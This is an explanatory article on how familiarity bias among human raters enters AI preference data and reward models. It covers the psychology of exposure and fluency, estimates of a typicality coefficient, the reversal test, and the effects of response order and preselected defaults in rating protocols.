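# Reducing familiarity bias when collecting human preferences for AI training

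## How preference data is collected and where familiarity enters

Developers train AI models such as chatbots partly on human preferences. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People tend to favor what they already know. This is familiarity bias when they favor an option because it is familiar, beyond what its merits or their considered values support. If the bias affects their choices, training can pass it on to the model, which will then lean toward conventional answers even when an unconventional one is just as good.

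One remedy for familiarity bias is to change how developers collect people's choices. Most of the possible changes come from survey research and behavioral economics, where researchers have studied them for other purposes. Few experiments have tested them on familiarity bias in AI preference data.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A rater is a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs. Suppose a rater reads the prompt "How should our town care for its elderly residents?" and two responses that are equally accurate and equally well argued. Response F proposes ordinary care homes. Response U proposes a time bank, where residents earn an hour of credit for each hour they spend helping an older neighbor and use the credit when they need help themselves. Apart from how well each fits the rater's own values, the main difference between the responses is that nearly everyone knows what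 a care home is, but few people have come across a time bank.

The rater answers on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale, which runs from one response being much better to the other being much better with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label, "chosen" or "rejected", before training. The two responses and the label make a preference pair. This reduction discards how strongly the rater preferred one response, so a rater who slightly prefers F leaves the same record as one who would never choose U.

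Next, developers train a reward model on many such pairs. This is a separate model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response and outputs a single number, $r$, as a score. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(F \succ U \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(F)}}{e^{r(F)} + e^{r(U)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(F) - r(U))}}$$

If F scores 1.7 and U scores 1.0, the formula gives F a 67% chance of winning. Only the gap of 0.7 matters, so scores of 10.7 and 10.0 would give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With the scores above, that penalty is 0.40 if the rater picked F and 1.10 if the rater picked U, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

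If 100 raters judge the pair and 67 pick F, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(67/33)$, or about 0.7. The reward model will reproduce that gap whatever its cause, because a label doesn't record whether the rater found F better or merely familiar.

In the last step the AI writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the AI toward higher scores. A penalty on drifting too far from the starting model keeps the process in check. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out what a familiarity bias does at this point. They use typicality as a measurable stand-in for familiarity: how predictable a response is to a language model trained on ordinary text. In their model, a response's score is its real quality $q$, plus a bonus for typicality, plus some noise. The bonus is the logarithm of $p$, the probability that the starting model gives the response,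 multiplied by the typicality coefficient $\alpha$, the weight that raters put on typicality with quality held fixed. The noise depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two responses to one prompt compete, and the gap between F and U comes to

$$r(F) - r(U) = q(F) - q(U) + \alpha \ln \frac{p(F)}{p(U)}$$

Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write F as U, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With quality equal, the score gap is $0.5 \times \ln 4$, about 0.69, which is the two-to-one split among raters from before. Zhang and colleagues also derive the model that scores best under the drift penalty, whose strength is $\beta$. From their result, the odds that this model writes F rather than U are

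$$\left(\frac{p(F)}{p(U)}\right)^{\gamma} e^{(q(F) - q(U))/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$, and when quality is equal the second factor is 1. With no bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the trained model still favors F four to one. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, $\gamma$ is 2 and the ratio becomes sixteen to one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the ratio above four thousand to one. A moderate bias among raters can therefore nearly eliminate U from the model's output. This result describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. It also requires $\alpha$ to be positive, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the case in real rating data.

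### Who gives the labels in 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the classic pipeline described above has changed. By 2024, open recipes often used direct preference optimization, which fits the AI to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and added rewards for answers that a program can check. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. But no program can check an answer about care for the elderly, so training on such questions still depends on preference judgments from people or models.

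AI companies mostly buy human labels from vendors. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, and the early ones partly serve to calibrate the work. The procedure is easiest to change during these early batches.

Many labels now come from an AI judge, a model that does the rater's job. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how AI judges decide, lists the public datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar as labeled by AI, and those from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, as labeled by people. For the leading commercial models, Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data as unknown. According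 to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a set of lecture slides, academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Familiarity bias doesn't fit the rule for human data well, because adding raters reduces noise but not a bias that most raters share.

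### Three routes to the familiar answer

A rater can come to choose F over U in three different ways, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

The content itself may be familiar. Response F uses words the rater has read many times ("residents", "nursing staff", "beds"), ideas the rater already associates with each other, and a social arrangement the rater has seen at work. The content would be familiar even if nothing on the page indicated which option is normal.

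The presentation may also mark F as the normal option. A prompt might mention that the town already runs two care homes, which makes F the status quo and U a departure from it. If this changes raters' choices, the change is a status quo effect, which behavioral economists have studied at length. An interface might preselect F, or count it as the choice if the rater does nothing, which can produce a default effect. Neither effect requires F to be familiar. If the prompt described a town that had run a time bank for thirty years, the status quo effect would favor U.

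The rater may also be unable to evaluate U. A rater with four minutes and no background in social care cannot tell whether people would keep helping once they had enough credit, or who would do the night shifts, and so falls back on F, whose workings are known. Of the three routes, this is the hardest to call a bias, since caution about an untested scheme can be sensible. It becomes a bias when the rater marks U down for being hard to judge, even though the written argument for U is as good as the one for F.

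### Mere exposure and ease of processing

Psychologists have two main findings on why familiar content appeals to people. The older is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without any reward. In the standard experiment, participants watch a slideshow of unfamiliar images, such as Chinese characters, in which some appear nine times and others three times or once. They then rate how much they like each image. A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking first rises with exposure and later falls. *Headlines win elections*, a study of exposure and voting, reports from earlier work that the effect is reliable at about ten presentations and reverses for some kinds of stimuli, especially at roughly thirty or more.

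Those numbers make it hard to explain a preference for care homes by mere exposure alone, because most adults have encountered the idea far more than thirty times.

However, liking may depend on how often something appears relative to its alternatives, rather than on the absolute number of exposures. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) separately varied how often an image appeared and how often its neighbors did. Participants saw some images nine times, and liked them more if the other images appeared less often than if they appeared more often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. The paper proposes that people like the more frequent image because it stands out. A preference pair that sets care homes beside a time bank also contrasts something raters encounter often with something they encounter less. But the experiments also found that relative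 exposure makes evaluations more extreme. For a rater with bad memories of a care home, that could cancel the gain in liking, so familiarity may not always help the more familiar option.

The other finding concerns processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Schwarz et al. (2021) review several decades of experiments on it. Their account is roughly that text is easier to process when the reader already knows its words and ideas, and that this ease is mildly pleasant. In one experiment, activity in the smiling muscles rose when people recognized a drawing easily. People notice the feeling more readily than its source, so they treat it as information about whatever they are judging. They rate an easily processed statement as truer when asked about truth, and a product with an easily pronounced name as safer when asked about risk. Any of these judgments could influence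 people who are asked which response is better, because the question is so broad.

The size and direction of such effects vary. In one experiment that Schwarz et al. describe, people judged invented food additives more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce, and perceived familiarity accounted for the link. Bahník and Vranka later reproduced the result with the original names but not with new ones. People sometimes see hard-to-process products as more innovative, and shoppers who want to stand out prefer them. A prompt that asked for fresh ideas about elder care might therefore weaken or reverse the bias toward F.

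Schwarz et al. report that fluency has more influence when one person sees both an easy item and a hard one than when different people see each alone, and side-by-side comparison is the standard format for preference data. People also rely more on fluency when they lack time, ability or motivation, so the rater who cannot evaluate U is probably also the one most swayed by how easily F reads. *The Divided Tribes of Fluency* (Wänke and Undorf, 2024) found that ease of understanding affects judgments of truth more than ease of perceiving does, while the reverse holds for aesthetic judgments. On a policy question, a clear explanation of how time credits work may therefore help U more than a clean font would.

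Schwarz et al. also say that concepts are easier to process when they often occur together in ordinary language. A language model's probabilities roughly capture this co-occurrence, which gives some reason to use typicality as a proxy for familiarity. The exposure and fluency experiments used images, names, fonts and advertisements, so it is an inference that the same mechanisms operate when a rater compares two chatbot answers.

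### Where a designer can intervene

A rating protocol is everything that fixes how a judgment is collected. A designer who wants to reduce familiarity bias can change it at several points:

- The responses on offer. Developers prefer pairs written by the model they are training, or a close relative. If that model seldom proposes anything like U, raters seldom get the chance to choose it, and no change to the rating itself will help.
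- Who rates. Someone who has belonged to a time bank finds U neither strange nor hard to evaluate.
- Order, preselection and any wording that marks one response as current practice. Changes here act on the presentation. They leave care homes as familiar as before.
- The instructions, including what "better" means and how to treat a proposal the rater has never met.
- Time, background information and discussion before the choice. These mainly serve the rater who cannot yet evaluate U. Supervision belongs here too, since people who feel observed rely less on feelings of ease, according to Schwarz et al.
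- Help during the task, such as an AI-written critique that sets out the weak points of both responses.
- The answer format. A scale without a tie forces a choice between F and U even from a rater who sees nothing between them, and familiarity may then settle it. Few raters can record "I cannot judge this one" unless the form has a box for it.
- How developers combine the labels. A majority vote turns 67 choices for F and 33 for U into a plain win for F, and the reward model never receives the 33.

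## Measuring familiarity bias and telling it from a considered preference

To show that a new rating protocol has reduced familiarity bias, a developer needs a measurement of the bias under the old one. Zhang and colleagues made probably the most direct attempt at this by estimating the typicality coefficient $\alpha$ from real ratings. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and later at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The statistical result is strong, but what it measures is less clear, and a preference for the familiar isn't always a mistake.

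### Estimating α from real ratings

The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as the measure of real quality and helpfulness as the reward a developer would train on. They then collected 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. If correctness covered everything that makes a response good, the more predictable response in each pair should have been rated more helpful only about half the time.

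To measure typicality they used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, which have had no preference training. A base model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability in light of the preceding text. The average logarithm of these probabilities, $\bar{\ell}$, is the response's typicality per token. The regression then has the Bradley–Terry form:

$$P(\text{F scores higher than U}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar{\ell}_F - \bar{\ell}_U)}}$$

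The best fit was $\alpha = 0.57$ with the first base model and $0.65$ with the second, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both estimates are far from zero, the value that would mean no lean toward typical text.

A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds of being the more helpful one. The paper also reports that the chance of winning rises by 17 to 19 percentage points, but over a span of two standard deviations, from one below the rival to one above it. With the first base model, the chance goes from about 41% to about 59%. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival is therefore about nine points more likely to win than one that is equally typical.

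Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The coefficients fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratio per standard deviation rose to about 1.8 because typicality varies more among these pairs.

HelpSteer contains scores for single responses, and the researchers formed the pairs afterwards. The estimate therefore doesn't come from side-by-side choices, where ease of reading seems to matter more, so the lean could be larger there.

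A second check measured how often the preferred response was also the more probable one, using 2,500 preference pairs from each of four more datasets and five smaller base models. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so the better response may often have been the more probable one too. UltraFeedback's labels also came from GPT-4, so its result concerns an AI judge's taste, and Skywork's labels have mixed origins. Only the other two datasets, OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and the second version of HelpSteer, had purely human ratings.

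### From a lean in the ratings to a narrower model

The exponent $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ from the previous section follows in a few steps. Training looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its drift from the starting model $p$. The drift is the average of $\ln(\pi/p)$ over the responses that $\pi$ writes. At the optimum, moving a little probability from U to F gains nothing, since the extra reward equals the extra penalty:

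$$r(F) - r(U) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(F)}{p(F)} - \ln\frac{\pi(U)}{p(U)}\right]$$

Rearranging gives the trained model's odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(U)} = \ln\frac{p(F)}{p(U)} + \frac{r(F) - r(U)}{\beta}$$

When quality is equal, the reward gap is the typicality bonus, $\alpha \ln(p(F)/p(U))$, so the right-hand side becomes $(1 + \alpha/\beta)\ln(p(F)/p(U))$, where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$.

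Even a slight initial lean can grow a lot. Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between two equally good answers, rather than four to one as before, and $\alpha$ is still 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is 2 and the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^2 = 2.25$, a split of about 69/31. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6 and the odds rise to $1.5^6 \approx 11.4$, a split of about 92/8.

The measured 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because the units don't match. The regression multiplied $\alpha$ by the average log-probability per token, while the formula multiplies it by the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. If two 300-token responses have averages that differ by 0.6, roughly one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs, their total log-probabilities differ by 180. Multiplying that by 0.57 gives a score gap above 100, which makes the more typical response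 nearly certain to win. In the data, its odds of winning were about 1.4 to 1.

For responses of equal length, the coefficient in the formula should be 0.57 divided by 300, or about 0.002. With $\beta = 0.1$, this makes $\gamma$ about 1.02 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent this close to 1 can have a large effect, because the ratio it is applied to is enormous. Ideal training would multiply the odds between two such responses by $1.42^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 33 when it is 0.1. If the responses differ in length, no single $\gamma$ fits.

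### What typicality picks up besides familiarity

Matching answers on correctness does not control for clarity, coherence, or how directly they address the question. If clearer answers also tend to be more predictable, then part of $\alpha$ is a reward for clarity, which no one would want to remove.

A positive $\alpha$ could partly reflect quality that the correctness score missed. According to *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), researchers have long assumed that more probable text is better, and they often use probability to assess quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this assumption by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences. Ratings generally rose with probability but fell among the most probable sentences, so a single linear coefficient cannot describe the whole range.

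Length is another problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length-related bias in human preferences. Length can also change the per-token average, since repetitive text becomes easier to predict as it continues. In an extreme case, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a direct reward for average token probability while training a model to follow instructions. The model's responses became much more predictable and grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, mostly through repetition, while their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. These responses were highly typical by the HelpSteer measure, but few people would call them familiar in a way that appeals to a rater.

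Adding length, clarity and coherence to the regression would show how much of $\alpha$ remains after controlling for them. Style may be harder to control for in this way. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where visitors compare chatbots, warns that the influence of style is hard to separate from users' actual preferences.

### Familiar wording and familiar arrangements

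Even a perfectly controlled $\alpha$ would mostly reflect wording. Typicality per token barely reflects whether the rater knows the arrangement that a response proposes, which is what matters in the elder-care example.

Suppose a base model is 3,000 times less likely to propose a time bank than a care home, and the rest of each text is equally predictable once the idea is stated. The difference in log-probability is then $\ln 3000$, about 8. Over 300 tokens, that averages 0.027 per token, less than a twentieth of the standard deviation. With $\alpha = 0.57$, this difference would change the chance of winning by about 0.4 of a percentage point. A regression on average typicality would therefore hardly detect even a strong dislike of time banks among raters.

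Using the probability of the whole response doesn't solve the problem, because a plain description of a time bank and an ornate description of it can have very different probabilities even though they propose the same thing. The amount of writing about an arrangement also doesn't track people's experience of it. Authors have written a great deal about universal basic income, which few people have lived under, and much less about the informal favors between neighbors that many people know well. A developer who wants to know whether raters are familiar with an arrangement would do better to ask them.

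### Pairs that would isolate familiarity

Researchers already build pairs of responses to isolate other biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs that differ in one feature and compares the choices of preference models with human labels. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) rewrites responses to change one irrelevant attribute while preserving quality, and includes 500 instances for each bias. It also controls length, except when length is the bias being studied.

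The same method would work for familiar wording. A writer produces two versions of the time-bank proposal with the same facts, reasons and length, one in stock phrases and the other in fresh ones. A separate group of readers confirms that the versions are equally clear. If raters still prefer the stock version, clarity can't explain their preference.

The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate when raters compare arrangements such as care homes and time banks, because these differ in their merits however they are worded. One solution is to invent two care schemes, A and B, and randomize which one each rater becomes familiar with. Half the raters see brief, neutral mentions of A in several earlier tasks, and the other half see mentions of B. Everyone then compares the same proposals for A and B. If A wins 58% of the time among raters who had seen A mentioned and 46% among those who had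 seen B mentioned, exposure accounts for the 12-point difference, since the merits were the same for both groups.

This design would probably understate the bias, because a few mentions during a rating job create much less familiarity than a lifetime of knowing what a care home is. The mentions must also give no information about how well the scheme works, or raters could reasonably learn from them.

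### Narrowing that preference labels did not cause

Familiarity bias is hard to identify from the trained model alone, without studying the raters. The bias may make a model's answers less varied after training, but output can also narrow for other reasons, and much of the narrowing can happen before the model is trained on any preference pairs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of training on different data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second was direct preference optimization, and the third was reinforcement learning with rewards that a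 program can check. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss in both versions, although it uses no preference labels. Raters could still have influenced it indirectly, since the Instruct examples came partly from GPT-4, whose training had used human preferences. The losses from preference optimization don't isolate the influence of human raters either, because a GPT model had judged some of the Instruct pairs. The $\gamma$ formula doesn't apply to the last stage, which had no penalty on drift.

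Some of the narrowing was an improvement, because wrong answers disappeared. On a basic programming test, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the lost diversity to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the disappearance of wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, they attribute 83% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers.

Other studies differ on which training stage affects diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward its target, depending on the model and the data. The results of Karouzos and colleagues fit this dependence better than a general rule about stages, since their two versions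 lost very different amounts of diversity at the same stage.

Reward models can add their own bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that they slightly favor text from the base model they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the value biases of reward models built on Llama and Gemma match differences in the probabilities that the two base models assign to words. A reward model might therefore favor typical answers even if its raters had no such preference, and changing the rating protocol would not remove this inherited bias.

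### When favoring the familiar is a mistake

Even if a careful experiment shows that raters choose care homes partly because they know them, the raters may still have good reasons for the choice. Philosophers have debated a closely related question about the status quo, and their arguments help separate good reasons from bad ones.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. Its main example is human intelligence. Many people think raising it, even safely, would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask those people whether lowering it would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.

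An increase and a decrease could both make things worse, but that would be a coincidence. If a quantity can take many values, probably only a few are ones where every small change makes things worse. Under the reversal test, anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease therefore has to explain why the current value is the right one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias, but the test doesn't prove that a proposed change is good.

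One good explanation is the difficulty of switching. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the metric system may be better than American units but not worth the expense of switching. A town that closes its care homes has to move frail residents, lay off staff and recruit volunteers, and a rater may reasonably count these burdens against the time bank.

Risk can also be a good explanation for preferring the familiar option, if the possible losses from switching outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that an untried option may also turn out better than expected. A rater who cites uncertainty therefore needs some reason to think the bad surprises are larger or more likely than the good ones. There may well be such a reason in elder care, because a failed night shift can kill someone.

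Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. In their example, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can offset the damage. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add new poison to stop the rise. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced their intelligence without any poison, so there is a strong initial case that the enhancement was good all along. Someone who makes both choices has already taken costs and risks into account.

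One reply is that we have a special reason to keep things that already exist. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could destroy it and use the rare material to make a slightly better statue. Cohen would keep *David*, because we should value the particular thing as well as the amount of beauty in it. People can also value a thing for its relation to them, as a bride may value her wedding dress. A large enough improvement can outweigh both reasons.

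Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this idea to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. A person who opposes both more and less intelligence might point out that either change would damage an existing way of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may be stronger. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

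Attachment can justify a rater's preference for keeping a particular care home with its residents, staff and history, but it gives no reason to recommend care homes to a new town that has neither care homes nor the alternative. Most raters also have no connection to the town in the prompt, so any attachment that counts belongs to the residents. Bostrom and Ord similarly count people's emotional reactions among the consequences to weigh, but not the evaluator's own liking for the status quo. Because a reward model learns from many prompts at once, it may still turn a justified preference for keeping one old care home into a general preference for care homes.

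### Turning the reversal test into a rating task

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, so a choice between care homes and a time bank could be restated as the share of care each provides. Suppose a town's time bank provides 20% of all care hours and its care homes provide the rest. Raters compare the current split with a proposal to raise the time bank's share to 25%, and separately with a proposal to lower it to 15%. A rater who rejects both then explains why 20% is right. Reasons such as moving costs or residents' attachments would suggest a considered preference, while a blank answer or a restatement of the preference would suggest bias.

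This version doesn't work if the town has no time bank, because the share can't fall below zero and there is nothing to reverse. The steps must also be small, because Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for large changes. The double reversal is an even worse fit. It could show that a time bank started during a staff shortage is worth keeping when the staff return, but that would only establish that extra care is good, not whether a time bank should replace a care home.

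A second version changes which option is the status quo. Nebel suggests asking whether a person would still prefer an option after learning that it was not the current one. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of California electricity customers that came close to doing this. One group had reliable service, and the other had unreliable service at lower rates. Both chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the first group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% chose their own and 5.8% chose the other group's. The customers were judging their own service, so the effect may differ in size for raters judging text.

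For elder care, half the raters would read that the town has run care homes for thirty years and is considering a time bank. The other half would read that it has run a time bank for thirty years and is considering care homes. Both groups would read the same descriptions of the two institutions. If 75% of the first group and 59% of the second chose care homes, the status quo would account for the 16-point difference.

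Some of those 16 points could reflect good reasons, which further versions of the prompt could help separate out. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, with new signs in place and drivers who already remember the new side. A prompt could likewise say that the change in care involves no expense or disruption and that everyone knows their new role. If raters believed this, any part of the difference that disappeared would have come from concern about the transition. Another version could make the current institution one month old. Pugh and colleagues argue that attachment depends largely on shared history, so a preference that remained just as strong for a month-old institution would be hard to defend as attachment of that kind.

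Swapping the status quo doesn't make the time bank familiar, though, so the average of 67% who chose care homes still reflects both the merits of care homes and the raters' familiarity with them. To separate the two, a developer would need the randomized exposure to invented schemes, or raters who already know both arrangements.

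## Randomizing order and neutralizing defaults

The order of the two responses is probably the easiest part of a rating protocol to change, because software can shuffle it for every rater. Removing a preselected answer or a label such as "current version" is nearly as easy. How much these changes help depends on how much of the preference for care homes comes from position and labels rather than from the care homes themselves.

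### Position and familiarity in one choice

The Bradley–Terry model can hold both influences if the score gap between F and U is split into parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(F)}{P(U)} = \Delta q + f + s\,k$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality, $f$ is the bias toward F due to familiarity, and $k$ is the advantage of appearing first. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when F comes first and $-1$ when it comes second.

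Suppose the responses are equally good, $f$ is 0.35 and $k$ is 0.4. When F comes first the log-odds are 0.75, and F wins 68% of the time. When it comes second they are −0.05, and it wins 49%. If software puts F first for a random half of the raters, F wins 58% on average. With no position effect at all it would win 59%. (The two differ slightly because the curve flattens toward the ends, so adding 0.4 helps F a little less than subtracting 0.4 hurts it.)

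Random order stops position from favoring either answer, but it barely changes $f$. Raters still prefer the care homes by about the margin that familiarity alone would produce.

Randomizing the order of responses breaks the link between position and typicality, which protects the estimate of the typicality coefficient $\alpha$. If a pipeline instead listed responses by their probability under the model, the more typical one would always come first. Position and typicality would then be impossible to tell apart, and the estimate would absorb the order effect.

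Always putting U first would make the data seem nearly free of familiarity bias, with F winning 49%, but only because 0.4 happens to be close to 0.35. Someone would also have to decide in advance which response in every pair is the unfamiliar one, and the order would handicap F even in pairs where F deserved to win by a little.

### Showing both orders and dropping inconsistent pairs

A developer can also show the pair to the same rater twice, once in each order. If all the judgments count, F again wins 58%. This balances the order exactly for every pair, not just on average, but it costs twice as much.

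A stricter rule keeps a pair only if the rater picks the same response both times. This sounds like a way to remove bias, and it does remove the order effect. Suppose the rater's two answers are independent, so that each is a fresh draw from the formula. Then, with equal quality,

$$\frac{P(\text{F both times})}{P(\text{U both times})} = e^{f+k} \times e^{f-k} = e^{2f}$$

Filtering cancels the position term and doubles the familiarity term. It removes about half of all pairs, and F wins 67% of those that remain. Filtering would also double a real difference in quality, which is why filtered data look cleaner, but it can't separate quality from familiarity.

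Independence is one extreme assumption. At the other extreme, each rater has a fixed leaning, and only raters who are nearly indifferent change their answer when the order changes. In that case, the filter removes about 19% of pairs, and F wins 60% of the rest. Real raters presumably fall between these extremes.

| Procedure | Share choosing F | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| F always first | 68% | 0.75 |
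| F always second | 49% | −0.05 |
| Random order | 58% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, every judgment kept | 58% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs dropped | 60–67% | 0.42–0.70 |
| No position effect | 59% | 0.35 |

A rater who changes their choice when a pair is shown again in reverse order isn't necessarily responding to the order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their usual favorite four times in five would be expected to agree with themselves at that rate ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). About a third of the pairs would therefore have failed a consistency check even though the pairs were identical. A developer could isolate the order effect by repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse, then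 comparing the two rates of disagreement.

Raters also have to make the second judgment without seeing their first answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one. Asking raters to confirm their earlier answer would therefore check very little, and that answer would itself become a default.

### How large order effects are

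Survey researchers have long known that the order of options affects answers. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin attributed this to satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. People who read a list think hardest about the early options and may stop there, while people who hear it read aloud remember the last ones best. If this explanation is right, raters who read two responses on a screen should favor the first, especially when they are tired or cannot judge the content.

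The evidence from AI rating shows little preference for the first response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair, and the second response won 41.6% of tasks against 36.5% for the first. Excluding undecided tasks, the second response won 53%, a $k$ of about 0.13 in the direction opposite to Krosnick and Alwin's prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters were right. The raters' separate helpfulness scores also favor the second response by about the same amount, but raters gave them while looking at both responses, so they don't show which explanation is right.

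Randomizing the order separates the effect of position from the quality of the responses, because neither position then holds better responses on average. Any departure from an even split between first and second must come from the order. In the worked example, the first response would win 60% of the time. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with randomized positions and found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges in the study favored it.

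An even split could still hide raters who lean in opposite directions, and reversed pairs are a better test for that. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of chatbots in ten Indian languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the responses switched, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This may overstate how consistent individual raters were, since the study settles each comparison by a majority of three votes. The figure is also far above the 68% for the returning participants, whose pairs were not reversed, so the two studies probably differ in how closely matched the responses in each pair were.

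*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured how often people chose the response in the same position when a pair was shown in both orders. They did so 20% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from random choice. Order may still have affected their choices, because a rater with clear preferences would score well below 24% anyway. An order effect would appear as a difference between the rates of choosing the first position both times and the last position both times, but for people the study reports only the larger rate. However, an effect as large as the one in the worked case would raise that rate to about 35%.

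A $k$ of 0.4 therefore looks too high for ordinary chatbot comparisons, and something near 0.1 or below is more plausible. With an order effect that small, shuffling can remove little bias, but it is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and protects against bias in pipelines where order correlates with typicality. These studies don't report order effects separately for pairs in which one response is unfamiliar. If the satisficing account is right, the effects should be largest for those pairs, because a rater who can't evaluate the time bank has the most reason to stop early.

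### Preselected answers

Default effects can be much larger. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Preselecting an option raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by an average of about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice.

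The results behind that average vary widely. Forty-six of the 58 effects were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues trace part of the variation to how people interpret a default. Defaults have a stronger effect when people see them as advice from whoever designed the choice, or as the status quo. They can also work because accepting them takes no effort. All three mechanisms could influence a paid rater. If the form opens with F already marked, the rater may suppose that the developer expects F, and leaving it marked is the fastest way to the next task.

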